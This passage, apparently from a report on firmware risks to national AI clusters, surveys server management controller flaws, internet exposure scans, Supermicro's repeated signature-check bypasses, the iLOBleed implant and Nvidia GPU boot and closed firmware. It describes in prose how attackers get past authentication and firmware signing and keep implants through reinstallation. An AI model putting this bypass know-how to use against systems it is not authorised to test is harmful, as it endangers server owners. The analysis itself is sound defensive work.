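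CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, had already described IPMI session hijacking in several makers' products. It had the same two causes, predictable sessions and a failure to enforce what the two sides had agreed. thenote.app's *VU#163057* preserves the text of the warning. Three teams made the same mistake in separate code, which suggests that the protocol is easy to implement badly. A state that wrote its own IPMI software could easily repeat the mistake.

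On 15 September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical authentication bypass and privilege escalation flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. Anyone could have read that code in the years since Google's researchers found the 2021 flaw in the same part of the project. Publishing source code lets a state look for such mistakes but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### Memory errors without the usual defences

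BMC software is mostly written in C and similar languages, in which the programmer must check that data fits into the memory set aside for it. If a check is missing, an attacker can exploit the gap by sending data over the network, just as a malicious component can by sending false lengths over the management bus.

Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team studied how well AMI's widely used BMC firmware resists such attacks. Its researchers, Tereshkin and Zabrocki, presented the work in 2023 as "Breaking BMC". Working without source code, they took a firmware image from a device and reconstructed how its programs worked. They found the 18 vulnerabilities and built the nine working exploits mentioned earlier.

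The most serious memory error was in the login code. According to NVIDIA, when the BMC logged a login attempt, it copied unchecked text from the attempt into a fixed-size buffer. Text that was too long could overwrite a stored address, and the BMC ran the code at that address immediately afterwards. An attacker without an account could use this to run their own code on the BMC.

Modern operating systems have defences that make such a bug harder to exploit. They load programs at random addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is. They mark the memory that holds data as non-executable, and they place a check value beside the data that reveals an overflow before the program uses the overwritten data. The firmware had none of these defences, and it didn't confine programs to a sandbox or check that they jumped only to expected places. NVIDIA reports that the exploit was "not difficult"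 as a result.

The missing defences also made smaller flaws more useful to attackers. An undocumented function let a logged-in user read and write the memory of the BMC's IPMI server. That program always loaded at the same address, so the researchers could find and turn on a hidden setting that enabled file downloads. A second flaw let them download files from outside the permitted folder, including the one with the BMC's password hashes. They obtained the full list of users and passwords separately, from a database that kept its encryption keys next to the encrypted passwords.

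HPE's older iLO 4 shares this weakness with AMI's product. Moore found a length check in its remote login service that treats a very large number as negative and lets it pass. The controller places its programs at predictable addresses and allows code to run from the stack, and Moore used the error to recover a machine's factory password without logging in. Servers with iLO 4 are about a decade old, so a new AI cluster would have it only in older supporting machines, if at all.

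There has been some progress. Moore reports less command injection than in the past, and several suspected flaws turned out to be harmless. AMI patched the flaws that Nvidia's team reported. A state can take mild encouragement from how much a capable team found without the supplier's help, although a foreign intelligence service could do the same work and keep the results secret.

### Keys and passwords that every unit shares

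A private key is supposed to exist in one place. If the supplier puts it in the firmware, every unit has the same key. Anyone who downloads an update can then extract the key and use it to impersonate a BMC to its administrator, or sometimes an administrator to the BMC.

Rapid7 (2013) reported that Supermicro's BMC firmware came with fixed private encryption keys (CVE-2013-3619). At the time, more than 35,000 Supermicro management interfaces were reachable from the internet. Supermicro published new firmware that appeared to address many of the problems Rapid7 had listed.

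The practice has continued since that fix. Moore's 2026 measurements include 13,669 devices using a private key available in published firmware and 24,604 with the manufacturer's default certificate. AMI's public firmware contains the private key that certifies Redfish clients, so an attacker can issue their own certificate for any BMC that accepts this kind of login. In a Huawei BMC program, the default key for the monitoring protocol SNMP carries full administrator rights. Resetting the administrator's password after an intrusion would leave that key in place.

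Shared default passwords cause the same problem and take less effort to exploit. Of the popular BMC brands whose factory passwords Rapid7 listed in 2013, only HP gave each machine a random one. In 2026, Moore still found 3,065 devices that accepted a published default password from one of five manufacturers. That count is a minimum because it includes only passwords the scan confirmed.

Unique factory passwords help only if the owner replaces them, and many don't. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service at 84 organisations that still had the password from their label. Of these, 269 were running HPE's final firmware release for iLO 4, so their owners had kept the firmware up to date but never changed the password. A survey of firmware versions would not have identified these 269 as vulnerable. The count of 694 is a minimum, because Moore tried only the all-digit passwords that HPE used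 on some machines, not the larger set with letters.

### How one flaw reaches many brands

Servers from different manufacturers can run the same firmware. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies whose products have used MegaRAC. The list includes both American and Chinese competitors. NIST's record for CVE-2024-54085 also includes nine products from NetApp, a storage company whose customers may not have known that they owned an AMI product.

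Shared code also slows repairs. AMI first has to write a patch. Each server maker then adds it to its own version, tests and signs the result, and publishes an update, which the operator installs. Once AMI's patch is public, an attacker can study it to work out what it fixes, while some manufacturers have yet to release an update for their machines.

Flaws in OpenBMC spread in much the same way. Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia, the Chinese company H3C and the largest cloud companies among OpenBMC's users. Vulners lists separate advisories from Intel and Google for the 2021 flaw. In July 2026 IBM fixed an OpenBMC flaw in its Power servers that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. IBM released the fix in its own firmware, under its own version number. A state that builds OpenBMC itself could apply a fix on the day it appears, if the hardware accepts the state's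 signature.

Moore also examined the BMC on Nvidia's BlueField-3, the DPU in GB200 compute trays. An attacker could use the IPMI flaws on a particular Nvidia controller only if its IPMI service is reachable over the network, which an operator can check with a scan.

CVE-2026-97631, a flaw made public in October 2026, shows the same pattern in the host's boot firmware, known as UEFI. The flaw has a severity score of 9.5 and is in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server makers base this firmware. According to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026), a Russian trade report, the boot firmware companies AMI, Insyde and Phoenix use the code, and Microsoft's version of the project also contains the flaw.

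A flaw in the UEFI code that boots a machine over the network lets an attacker on that network overflow a fixed-size memory buffer by sending oversized error messages during boot. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) traces the faulty length calculation to April 2008. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on, bypassing one of the main protections against an attacker who has taken over the management controller.

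Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, points out that the attack works only with certain network boot settings, during a few moments of start-up, and needs tuning for the target hardware. An attacker who gets the tuning wrong will probably just crash the machine. A large cluster is a better target than most, though, because operators often install its nodes over the network, and the nodes run identical firmware, so an attacker who tuned the attack for one node could use it on all of them. An attacker who controls a BMC may also be able to restart the host and select network boot instead of waiting for a suitable moment.

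EDK II's network code had already produced a group of flaws known as PixieFail. According to CERT/CC's warning, reposted on thenote.app as *VU#132380*, these flaws could also let attackers run code during network boot. The researchers and developers who worked on PixieFail read code close to the 2008 mistake but did not fix it.

### How many controllers are open

The best measurements of these problems come from Moore's August 2026 research. To find devices exposed to the internet, Moore combined the results of 79 searches of Shodan, a database of internet-connected devices, into a list of 170,869 addresses. The scanner contacted each address, identified the device's manufacturer and model, and ran only the tests written for that kind of device. For comparison, Moore applied the same tests to an anonymised sample of devices from companies' internal inventories. The percentages in the table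 below are shares of all the devices counted in its top row.

| Measure | Public internet | Company inventories |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices in the count | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Answer IPMI | 50,945 (40.6%) | 72,996 (56.0%) |
| Send a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Open without credentials, by flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without credentials, with the 2026 findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

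The last two rows describe the same machines. Moore's findings showed that many more of them were open than anyone had published, though the machines themselves had not become less secure. Testing internal devices against every previously known flaw of this kind would have found about 28 percent of those that were actually open. The same tests on devices exposed to the internet would have found fewer than one in ten. These rows exclude machines that an attacker could enter by cracking a password hash.

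The difference between the internet and company networks comes partly from how hosts were counted. The internet total includes decoys that researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers, although the scanner does not run its tests on them. In a slightly larger version of the count, Moore classified 27,796 of 126,151 hosts as decoys. Removing about that many from the table's total would raise the internet figure from 22.9 to roughly 29 percent, about the same as inside companies. The gap in password hashes would narrow but remain. Moore also suspects survivor bias, since owners tend to lose or fix the weakest machines on the internet quickly.

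The numbers are good estimates, not exact rates. Moore's companion talk at DEF CON, another security conference, gives a rise from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent inside companies. That measure also counts default and weak passwords, which should make all the figures higher. Its final internet figure is nevertheless lower, possibly because the talk's internet data came partly from a different scan. The scans may also have missed some open machines, because one of the tests for OpenBMC takes an hour or more per device and is off by default.

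"Open" in these tables means that an attacker can get into the BMC, which does not always give access to its host. Moore found that attackers could often combine flaws to gain administrator or full system rights on the BMC, but that replacing the firmware was harder and reaching the host's memory was harder still. Most of the 123 findings in the research require a valid login. The large increase in open machines comes from a few flaws in very common software.

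Other surveys broadly support these findings. Lava's July 2026 study found 36,872 controllers on the internet and got a password hash from 24,650, or two thirds, close to the 59.4 percent of hosts answering IPMI in Moore's scan. *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*, a 2013 paper by Bonkoski, Halderman and others at the University of Michigan, reported an early survey of exposed controllers. Moore gives its result as about 100,000 devices, some 40 percent of them vulnerable. His 2026 scan found 83,659 BMCs. The methods differ too much to calculate a trend, but the problem clearly persists.

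None of these studies measured AI clusters separately. A competently run national cluster would keep its BMCs off the internet, so the company figures are the closer comparison. Such a cluster would probably be newer and more uniform than a typical company's machines. Its nodes would tend to share the same flaws and settings, leaving either nearly all of them open to attack or nearly none.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

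Criminals have used BMC flaws for years. According to Moore, CVE-2017-12542 is the most exploited flaw in HPE's iLO, and attackers installed the JungleSec ransomware through BMCs in 2018. In 2021, researchers found iLOBleed, an implant in iLO 4 firmware. In 2026, Lava found an iLO 4 login page where an intruder had posted a demand for 0.3 bitcoin, but it could not confirm that the intruder had encrypted any data.

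The strongest official evidence of exploitation concerns the MegaRAC header flaw, CVE-2024-54085. On 25 June 2025 CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's record gives 16 July as the deadline for applying the supplier's remedy or, if there was none, for stopping use of the product. The catalogue entry does not identify the attackers or victims. Eclypsium explained on its podcast that CISA adds a flaw only after checking reports of how someone used it, so the listing is better evidence than a rumour or a laboratory demonstration.

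The public record probably understates the number of attacks on BMCs, partly because few organisations monitor them for intrusions. Ransomware operators reveal their attacks to demand payment, but an intelligence service that wanted to copy a model, or to keep the ability to halt a training run, would have good reason to stay hidden.

### What had been fixed by December 2026

| Flaw | State of the fix |
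|---|---|
| IPMI password hash, CVE-2013-4786 | No patch is possible within the standard |
| OpenBMC login bypass, CVE-2021-39296 | OpenBMC fixed it in its source code |
| Nvidia's 18 findings in AMI firmware | AMI issued patches and coordinated updates with its customers |
| MegaRAC header flaw, CVE-2024-54085 | Fixed from versions 12.7 and 13.5; server makers supply their own updates |
| Cisco login bypass, CVE-2026-20093 | Cisco fixed it in April 2026 |
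| Moore's 2026 findings | runZero disclosed OpenBMC flaws in September; work with other suppliers continues |
| UEFI network boot flaw, CVE-2026-97631 | EDK II fixed the source code on 15 October; server updates are still arriving |

AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that HPE's first corrected versions for the UEFI flaw are dated 11 to 13 November, about four weeks after the source code fix. Anthropic, one of the companies whose AI models found the flaw, expects the remaining updates to take months. At the start of December, ThreatRoundup reported no known attacks, but exploit code was already public.

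The BMC flaws reported in 2026 are further from being fully fixed. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, MegaRAC, HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC and Supermicro's controllers. In early December, runZero was still withholding details of individual flaws until the suppliers had finished their part. Moore had prepared 35 advisories for eight suppliers and left the section on specific bugs out of the published DEF CON slides for the same reason. An operator could therefore know that its BMCs were affected but be unable to find out exactly how or to install a fix.

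Most of Moore's recommended measures need no patch and no permission from a supplier. Moore recommends turning off IPMI wherever the machine works without it and closing the local channel from the host. Each BMC should also have its own username and password and, where possible, its own network segment, so that an attacker who gets into one BMC can't contact the next.

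## Failed signature checks and implants that survive reinstallation

An attacker who logs in to a BMC with a stolen password loses access once the owner changes the password. To stay longer, the attacker can write code into the BMC's flash memory. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks does not remove that code, because neither changes the BMC's flash memory. Signature checks should stop the attacker from installing such code, but researchers have found BMCs from several manufacturers that install firmware or run files that their supplier never signed.

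### Checks at update and checks at start-up

Supermicro's BMCs follow the usual procedure for a signed update. Researchers at Binarly, where Matrosov and Pagani work, reconstructed it from the firmware:

1. Supermicro computes a hash of the new image, usually with the SHA-512 algorithm, and signs the hash with its private key.
2. An administrator uploads the image. The BMC takes the signature from the uploaded file and the public key from the firmware it is already running.
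3. The BMC recomputes the hash over those parts of the image that count as signed.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and writes the image to flash only if they match.

This signature check runs once, before the image goes into flash, so it misses code that gets there by another route. An attacker might write to the flash through the hardware bridges in older ASPEED chips, with a programming clip attached to the flash chip in a warehouse, or from a program that already has full rights on the BMC. An attacker with those rights can also change the stored public key or skip the check.

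A check at every start-up covers these cases. Fixed code in the chip, or a separate root of trust, checks the first program in flash, which checks the next, and so on. An altered program fails its check however it got there, provided the chain extends that far. But a BMC can run for months between restarts, and code inserted into its memory can keep running until the next one. The check also accepts an old, flawed version that the supplier once signed, unless the device enforces a minimum version. If updates are not checked before they are written, an attacker could install a useless image so that the BMC would not start, and could sabotage a cluster by doing this across it.

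Both checks have failed in HPE's products. Black Hat's *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021), a conference talk, lists one flaw that let an attacker bypass the signature check on updates (CVE-2018-7078) and another that let an attacker bypass secure boot on the iLO 5 (CVE-2018-7113). An attacker who wants to permanently replace the firmware on a BMC with both checks generally has to defeat both.

Supermicro's documentation for its X13SEM-F board advertises a root of trust for the BMC firmware, but Binarly found that the BMC checks only the bootloader at start-up. The kernel, which the bootloader loads next, runs unchecked. A modified kernel that got past the update check would therefore run at every start.

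### How Supermicro's check failed

Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. A BMC image has several regions, including the bootloader, the kernel, the file system and the settings. The supplier signs only some of them, because others, such as the settings, differ between machines. The BMC therefore needs a list of the regions to hash, and Supermicro's BMCs read this list from a table inside the uploaded image.

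That was the design error, because an attacker who writes the image also writes the table. The table could point the check at an intact copy of Supermicro's signed content while the BMC installed different code at the location it boots from. The hash matched and the signature was genuine, so the attacker did not need to break the cryptography or steal a key. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the next two flaws describes the same trick, in which a crafted image redirects the check to a fake table in an unsigned region.

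Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes:

| Fixes released | What they changed | What Binarly found |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Limited where regions could lie and which could count as signed | A way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937), and the same error in a separate version of the check on other boards (CVE-2025-6198) |
| September 2025 | Required the table to be in a fixed place | Ways around both fixes (CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007) |
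| January 2026 | Made it impossible to alter the table without changing the signed hash | No remaining way around the check by rearranging the image |

Supermicro's January 2025 fix restricted what a false table could list but still let the attacker supply the table, so Binarly wrote one that obeyed the new limits. The next fix tied the table to a fixed position but, on one of the two boards Binarly tested, removed the January limits. Both fixes blocked the particular image that the researchers had sent as proof but left the underlying error in place. A buyer reading the release notes would have seen the problem listed as fixed each time.

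Binarly's review of the final code, *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), confirmed that it works, with two reservations. On the X13SEM-F, the older checks ran in a protected environment separate from the BMC's main operating system. Supermicro put the new ones in an ordinary software library, where an attacker with full rights on the BMC could bypass them. Ivanov found no clear reason for the move.

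Supermicro also kept the same signing keys, so the signatures on its older, flawed images remain valid. The new check happens to reject those images because their regions are laid out differently. Matrosov and Pagani warn that downgrades could become possible again. If Supermicro switched to new keys and its firmware stopped accepting the old ones, the old images would fail the check whatever their layout.

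An attacker must already be a BMC administrator to exploit any of these flaws directly, which is partly why Supermicro scored the two September 2025 flaws at 7.2 out of 10. The login flaws and the local channel from the host often provide that access. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, a news report from September 2025, describes another route: an attacker who broke into a server that distributes updates could replace the genuine images with malicious ones, which administrators would then install. An operator can guard against this by comparing the file's hash with the one the supplier publishes, unless the attacker has changed that hash too.

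There is no public sign that attackers have used the flaws. In the official record that Supermicro (2026) filed for CVE-2025-12006, CISA's assessment of 17 January lists no exploitation but rates the possible technical impact as total. By 26 January Binarly had published a working demonstration image, so an unpatched BMC is now easier to attack. Supermicro told owners in its January 2026 bulletin that every affected board needs a BMC update and that some need a transitional version first, so operators have to update those machines twice.

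### Other ways to get past a check

Moore's 2026 survey found weaknesses at five other points where a BMC or server should reject altered files. The slides identify the manufacturers only by letter.

Moore found no signature in one manufacturer's firmware image, only a CRC32 checksum. A CRC32 is a 32-bit number that engineers calculate from data with a public formula to detect accidental damage. The formula uses no secret key, so anyone who alters the image can calculate a matching checksum. Another manufacturer used RSA signatures, but its BMC read the public key from a file that users could upload and overwrite, so anyone who replaced the file could choose whose signatures the BMC would accept.

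The checking code can also have memory errors. It often has to read an image's tables and lengths before it has verified the image, so it processes an attacker's data with high privileges. Moore found an overflow in one manufacturer's verifier. Nvidia's team had found two in Supermicro's verifier (CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239), along with the original design flaw. Suppliers can reduce this risk by verifying one signature over the whole file before running any code that interprets its contents.

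Some attacks don't change the firmware image. BMCs let operators save a machine's settings to an archive and load them later, which is useful when hundreds of machines need the same configuration. On one manufacturer's BMCs, an altered archive could add a file that the BMC then ran with full rights at every start-up. The archive had no signature, and the BMC calculated a checksum for it but ignored the result. Several layers of encryption and encoding hid the contents, but the older Supermicro firmware that Moore unpacked as an example contained every key needed to remove them.

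Moore demonstrated the archive flaw, CVE-2026-65221, on about four generations of hardware and rated its severity medium. It may be more serious for a state that checks its machines by comparing firmware hashes, because the firmware still matches the supplier's version exactly and a reset does not clear the added file. An inspection would also have to cover the stored settings, which legitimately differ from one machine to the next.

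### Leaked keys and leaked source code

If the private key leaks, even a perfect check will accept firmware that an attacker signs with it. In 2023 a ransomware group published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards. In that data, Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than a hundred. Boot Guard checks a computer's boot firmware against a key fingerprint that the manufacturer burns permanently into the hardware. The owner cannot change that fingerprint, so a computer that relies on a leaked key will keep accepting firmware signed with it. The products were mostly PCs and laptops, but servers also use permanently stored keys.

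In 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, a vulnerability caused by several manufacturers shipping products with sample platform keys that AMI had supplied only as a reference example. The platform key is at the top of a host's secure boot system, and its holder can change which other keys the host accepts. The manufacturers used the sample keys even though the certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", and one of the private keys was publicly available on GitHub for months. Supermicro was among the manufacturers affected and says it has fixed the problem.

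Binarly also found test keys in Supermicro's BMC firmware, which used them to validate parts of the image at start-up. Supermicro responded that separate code also authenticates the image with its production keys, but that code was the update check Binarly had just bypassed.

Leaked source code is less dangerous than a leaked key because it does not let anyone sign firmware, but it does make flaws much easier to find. Source code for AMI's MegaRAC leaked in a 2021 breach by the RansomExx ransomware group. Eclypsium's researchers studied it and found some of the MegaRAC login flaws they later reported to AMI, but others who have the code could keep the flaws they find secret.

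To replace a leaked key across a fleet, the supplier generates a new key pair and builds firmware that contains the new public key. The supplier has to sign this firmware with the old key, since that is the only one the machines accept. The operator installs the firmware on every machine, and it must then reject anything signed with the old key. A machine that misses the update remains open to the attacker. If the update succeeds on 99.9 percent of the 25,000 compute trays in a 100,000-GPU cluster, 25 trays still accept the leaked key. Spare boards in the warehouse also accept it until someone updates them.

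When a key's fingerprint is burned into the chip, the owner can switch to a new key only if the designers provided a way to do so. Otherwise the owner has to replace the part or accept the risk. A machine that already has an implant may also falsely report that an update was installed.

Even planned key changes are slow. Microsoft's 2011 certificates for secure boot expired in June 2026, and their replacements date from 2023. Supermicro had to issue new boot firmware to support the change. In 2025, Binarly found a flaw in a program signed under one of the 2011 certificates. Microsoft added 14 hashes to the list of programs that secure boot blocks, rather than withdrawing the certificate, which would also have blocked the other programs that depended on it. Blocking individual programs would not be enough if a key leaked, because whoever held the key could keep signing new ones.

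### The iLOBleed implant

In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported finding an implant, which it named iLOBleed, in the iLO management controllers of HP servers. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the company had been investigating incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* adds that Amnpardaz had seen the implant only in Iran. Attackers had therefore been using it for about a year, and possibly almost two, before the public knew of it.

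The implant was disguised as one of the firmware's own modules. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, the implant blocked the update, displayed a fake upgrade screen and then reported the new version number in the web interface and elsewhere. The attackers' one visible mistake was keeping the old login page, which HP had redesigned between versions. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screen that shows version 2.55 on the login page from version 2.30.

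The attackers set iLOBleed to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly, at intervals. An organisation that reinstalled the operating system and restored its data could lose everything again, and nothing on the disks would explain why. Amnpardaz judged that only a well-resourced group could have afforded such an implant, and called using it to destroy data "a blatant mistake" because destruction makes discovery more likely. But it may not have been a mistake if the attackers wanted to keep an organisation from recovering, since the implant survives each reinstallation.

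Amnpardaz did not name a culprit. SecurityWeek notes that the United States and Israel are suspected of earlier sophisticated cyberattacks on Iran, but that is not evidence about this one. It is also unclear how the implant first got into the servers. The attackers may have exploited old iLO firmware over the network or started from a host they had already taken over.

HPE (2022) told customers that the underlying flaw, CVE-2017-12542, affected only iLO 4 and that it had issued a patch in 2017. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a poster from Amnpardaz replied that their company had seen attacks on fully patched servers. If the implant was already there, it faked the patch's installation. Otherwise, an attacker could install an older, vulnerable version of the firmware, infect the BMC and upgrade it again. The newer iLO 5 could refuse downgrades,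 but only if the owner had turned that protection on. The poster knew of no such option on older servers.

Both accounts can be true, because HPE was describing which firmware versions contain the flaw and Amnpardaz was describing what an attacker can do on a server that still accepts those versions. Amnpardaz's warning matters more to an owner deciding whether a patched server is clean. The two companies disagree about the iLO 5. HPE called it unaffected, but Amnpardaz said it had seen attacks on servers of that generation, though it found the persistent implant only on iLO 4.

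The poster also wrote that there was no trusted way to verify a server's firmware directly. Later in January 2022, Amnpardaz released an open-source scanner. According to Padvish's *What is iLO?*, it copies the iLO firmware and compares the copy with a list of known versions. This is better than reading a version number, but the comparison is only as reliable as the copy, and a more careful implant might alter what the scanner receives.

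Eclypsium counted 7,799 iLO controllers on the internet. Of these, 5,126 were iLO 4 and 2,322 were iLO 3, so more than 95 percent were from generations without a hardware root of trust.

### How many implants there are

iLOBleed is the only implant found inside a BMC in Moore's history of BMC attacks from 2013 to 2026. JungleSec and similar ransomware got in through BMCs, but attacked the host. There are more known cases in other firmware, though still not many. In 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a spying group that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives. In 2018 the Slovak company ESET found LoJax, an implant in the boot firmware of computers under attack.

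BMC implants may be rare. Moore found that replacing firmware was harder than bypassing logins, and an implant may need separate work for each model and version. Criminals who want a ransom can reach the host through the remote console without an implant. Developers of an implant also risk crashing a controller and drawing attention. If many groups were using implants across many servers, someone would probably have found a second implant by now.

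Poor detection could produce the same record. The Record reported that very few security tools could detect malicious activity at the BMC level. TechSpot quotes Moore calling BMCs an "under-monitored, under-patched" attack surface. The number of discoveries depends on how many implants exist and on the chance of finding each one, which nobody has measured. A single discovery would suggest about two implants if that chance were one in two, but about a hundred if it were one in a hundred.

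There is some evidence that implants can exist for years before researchers find them. In 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an internal NSA catalogue that included an implant for the boot firmware of Dell servers. Five years later, ESET discovered LoJax, which it described as the first UEFI firmware implant caught in a real attack.

Rarity is the more convincing explanation for why so few implants by ordinary criminals have been found, since criminals have easier methods. It is much weaker for intelligence services, which have the resources to do the work. Amnpardaz's investigators had wiped disks and an outdated login page as clues. An implant that copied passwords or encryption keys and displayed the correct page would have given them neither.

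## Closed firmware in GPUs, network adapters and data-processing units

Outsiders have found so many flaws in BMC firmware partly because they can take it apart. Moore collected firmware images from 40 manufacturers for the 2026 research. For 33 of them, at least one image could be unpacked into a complete file system with ordinary tools and no keys. The public knows much less about the firmware in GPUs, network adapters and DPUs, although these devices handle the model and its training data directly.

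### How an Nvidia GPU starts

Besides the cores that do its arithmetic, a data-centre GPU contains several small processors that run firmware. Two of them matter most at start-up on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on its successor, Blackwell. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware before it runs. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the program that manages the rest of the chip. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, sets out the sequence for programmers working on an open-source driver:

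1. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, from code in read-only memory inside the chip. It completes its own secure boot without help from the host.
2. The driver on the host polls a status register until the FSP is ready.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a first program, the FMC. The message also contains a SHA-384 hash of that program, an RSA signature of about 3,000 bits and the public key for checking it.
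4. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
5. The FMC checks and loads the GSP resource manager (GSP-RM), which then manages the GPU for as long as it is in use.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a program and send the matching public key, so the check can't show that Nvidia signed the program unless the FSP can recognise Nvidia's key. The usual solution is to burn a hash of the right key into the chip. Nvidia almost certainly does something similar, but the kernel documentation does not explain it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a detailed 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University, confirms that Nvidia signs both programs but doesn't explain it either. A state would want to know where the reference value is stored and whether Nvidia can change it, because that determines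 what happens if the key leaks.

The order of the checks looks sound. According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the FMC out of the host's memory and then verifies the copy, and the FMC does the same with GSP-RM. Verifying either program while it was still in the host's memory would let an attacker on the host swap it between the check and the start.

Some boards also have an external root of trust, a chip made by the American company Microchip. Both this chip and the FSP's read-only code check the FSP's firmware, so an attacker who wants to replace that firmware has to get past both.

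The previous generation, Ampere, started up in more stages. A different security processor, SEC2, ran from read-only code and checked a program called the Booter, which then loaded GSP-RM. The driver had to extract some of the code from the GPU's boot firmware, run several preparatory stages and coordinate two processors. Hopper replaced most of this with one message. This removes a lot of host code that could go wrong, but moves more of the sequence inside the chip, where outsiders cannot observe it.

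Even the outline of this sequence is not fully settled. According to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in it on Hopper and Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver code that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. Blackwell may have two ways to start, but a reviewer would need Nvidia to confirm which one a particular machine uses.

The FSP also lets software read and change some of the GPU's settings without a firmware update. These include memory error correction, NVLink configuration and confidential computing mode. Each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value that applies from the next start. Two GPUs with identical firmware can therefore behave differently, so an inspector has to compare their settings as well.

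### What the open driver leaves closed

NVIDIA offers two versions of its Linux kernel driver, an open one with published source code and a proprietary one. Both come from the same code, but Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open version. Anyone running a GB200 cluster can therefore read and compile the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. This is useful because code in the kernel can do almost anything on the host.

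Closed code remains above and below the kernel driver. Above it are the libraries that AI programs call, including Nvidia's CUDA software, which are the same whichever driver version the owner chooses. Below it is GSP-RM. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, a report from the time of Linux 6.7, quotes Nvidia's explanation that its traditional driver, the resource manager, now has one part that runs on the host's processors and another, GSP-RM, that runs on the GPU. Nvidia publishes the source code only for the host's part.

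GSP-RM initialises the GPU, manages its power and resources, and reports memory faults. The open driver requests these services by sending commands. Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 kinds of command from Nvidia's developer kit. Someone reading the driver's source code can see which command it sends and how it handles the reply, but not how the GPU carries out the command.

File sizes give another rough indication. The firmware that Nvidia contributed to Linux for three GPU generations totalled 62 megabytes. AMD's firmware folder was 80 megabytes, but it covered more than a decade of its GPUs, including its Instinct accelerators for data centres. Size is a poor measure of complexity, since the files can contain data and near-identical copies for different chips. Still, Nvidia seems to have moved an unusual amount of work into firmware.

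GSP-RM is also unusual for firmware because the GPU does not store it. Nvidia normally includes both GSP-RM and the FMC in its driver package, and the host supplies them when it starts the GPU. The count of 270 images in a GB200 rack came from Nvidia's firmware release notes, so it probably leaves them out. If a state carefully controlled firmware updates but let administrators install new drivers freely, they would be replacing the GPU's main management program without review.

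The driver and firmware versions also have to match. Phoronix reports that the interface between them was not stable, so each new driver version came with its own firmware. Nvidia still tells people who compile the open modules to use exactly the same version as the rest of the package. A state therefore could not update the driver while keeping a GSP-RM version it had already examined.

The state can at least obtain GSP-RM, because programmers already extract the file from the public driver package for use with open drivers such as Nouveau. It can then compare the file's hash across machines and try to reverse-engineer the program, but it cannot load a corrected version because the FMC would reject the signature.

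### What researchers learned from outside

Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's work from the owner of the machine. The customer's programs run in an encrypted virtual machine on the main processor, which exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system and the BMC, watch traffic between the processor and the GPU, and try to install different GPU firmware. It does not protect against an attacker who stops the machine.

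It also assumes that Nvidia's signed firmware is trustworthy. A state that turned the mode on would depend less on its hosts and BMCs and more on Nvidia's closed code.

The researchers used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU at a time to a protected virtual machine. Nvidia supports confidential computing only with the open kernel driver, which they could modify to record each command and the processor it went to. The CUDA software is closed, so they substituted their own version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and logged CUDA's calls to it. They then compared these records with Nvidia's patents, which give more detail than its public papers but in broad legal language.

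The researchers worked out the roles of four kinds of component. The FSP checks and starts the GSP's firmware. The GSP establishes a master secret with the driver and handles the driver's requests. SEC2 verifies and decrypts commands and wipes memory after use. Copy engines move large amounts of data, encrypting or decrypting it as they do. The driver and GPU derive 44 keys from the master secret, 32 of them for the copy engines.

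One of these findings is that when the driver needs data from the GPU's protected memory, the GSP reads it, encrypts it and writes it to the host's memory. Hostile code in GSP-RM could read this data without breaking the encryption, because the GSP holds the keys for that channel and handles the data before encrypting it.

#### Blocked and exposed registers

In ordinary mode, a host administrator can use PCIe to freely read and change a GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the device and read its state. An attacker who has reached the host through a BMC can therefore also reach a model in the GPU's memory. Confidential computing turns on a firewall that should block most of this access.

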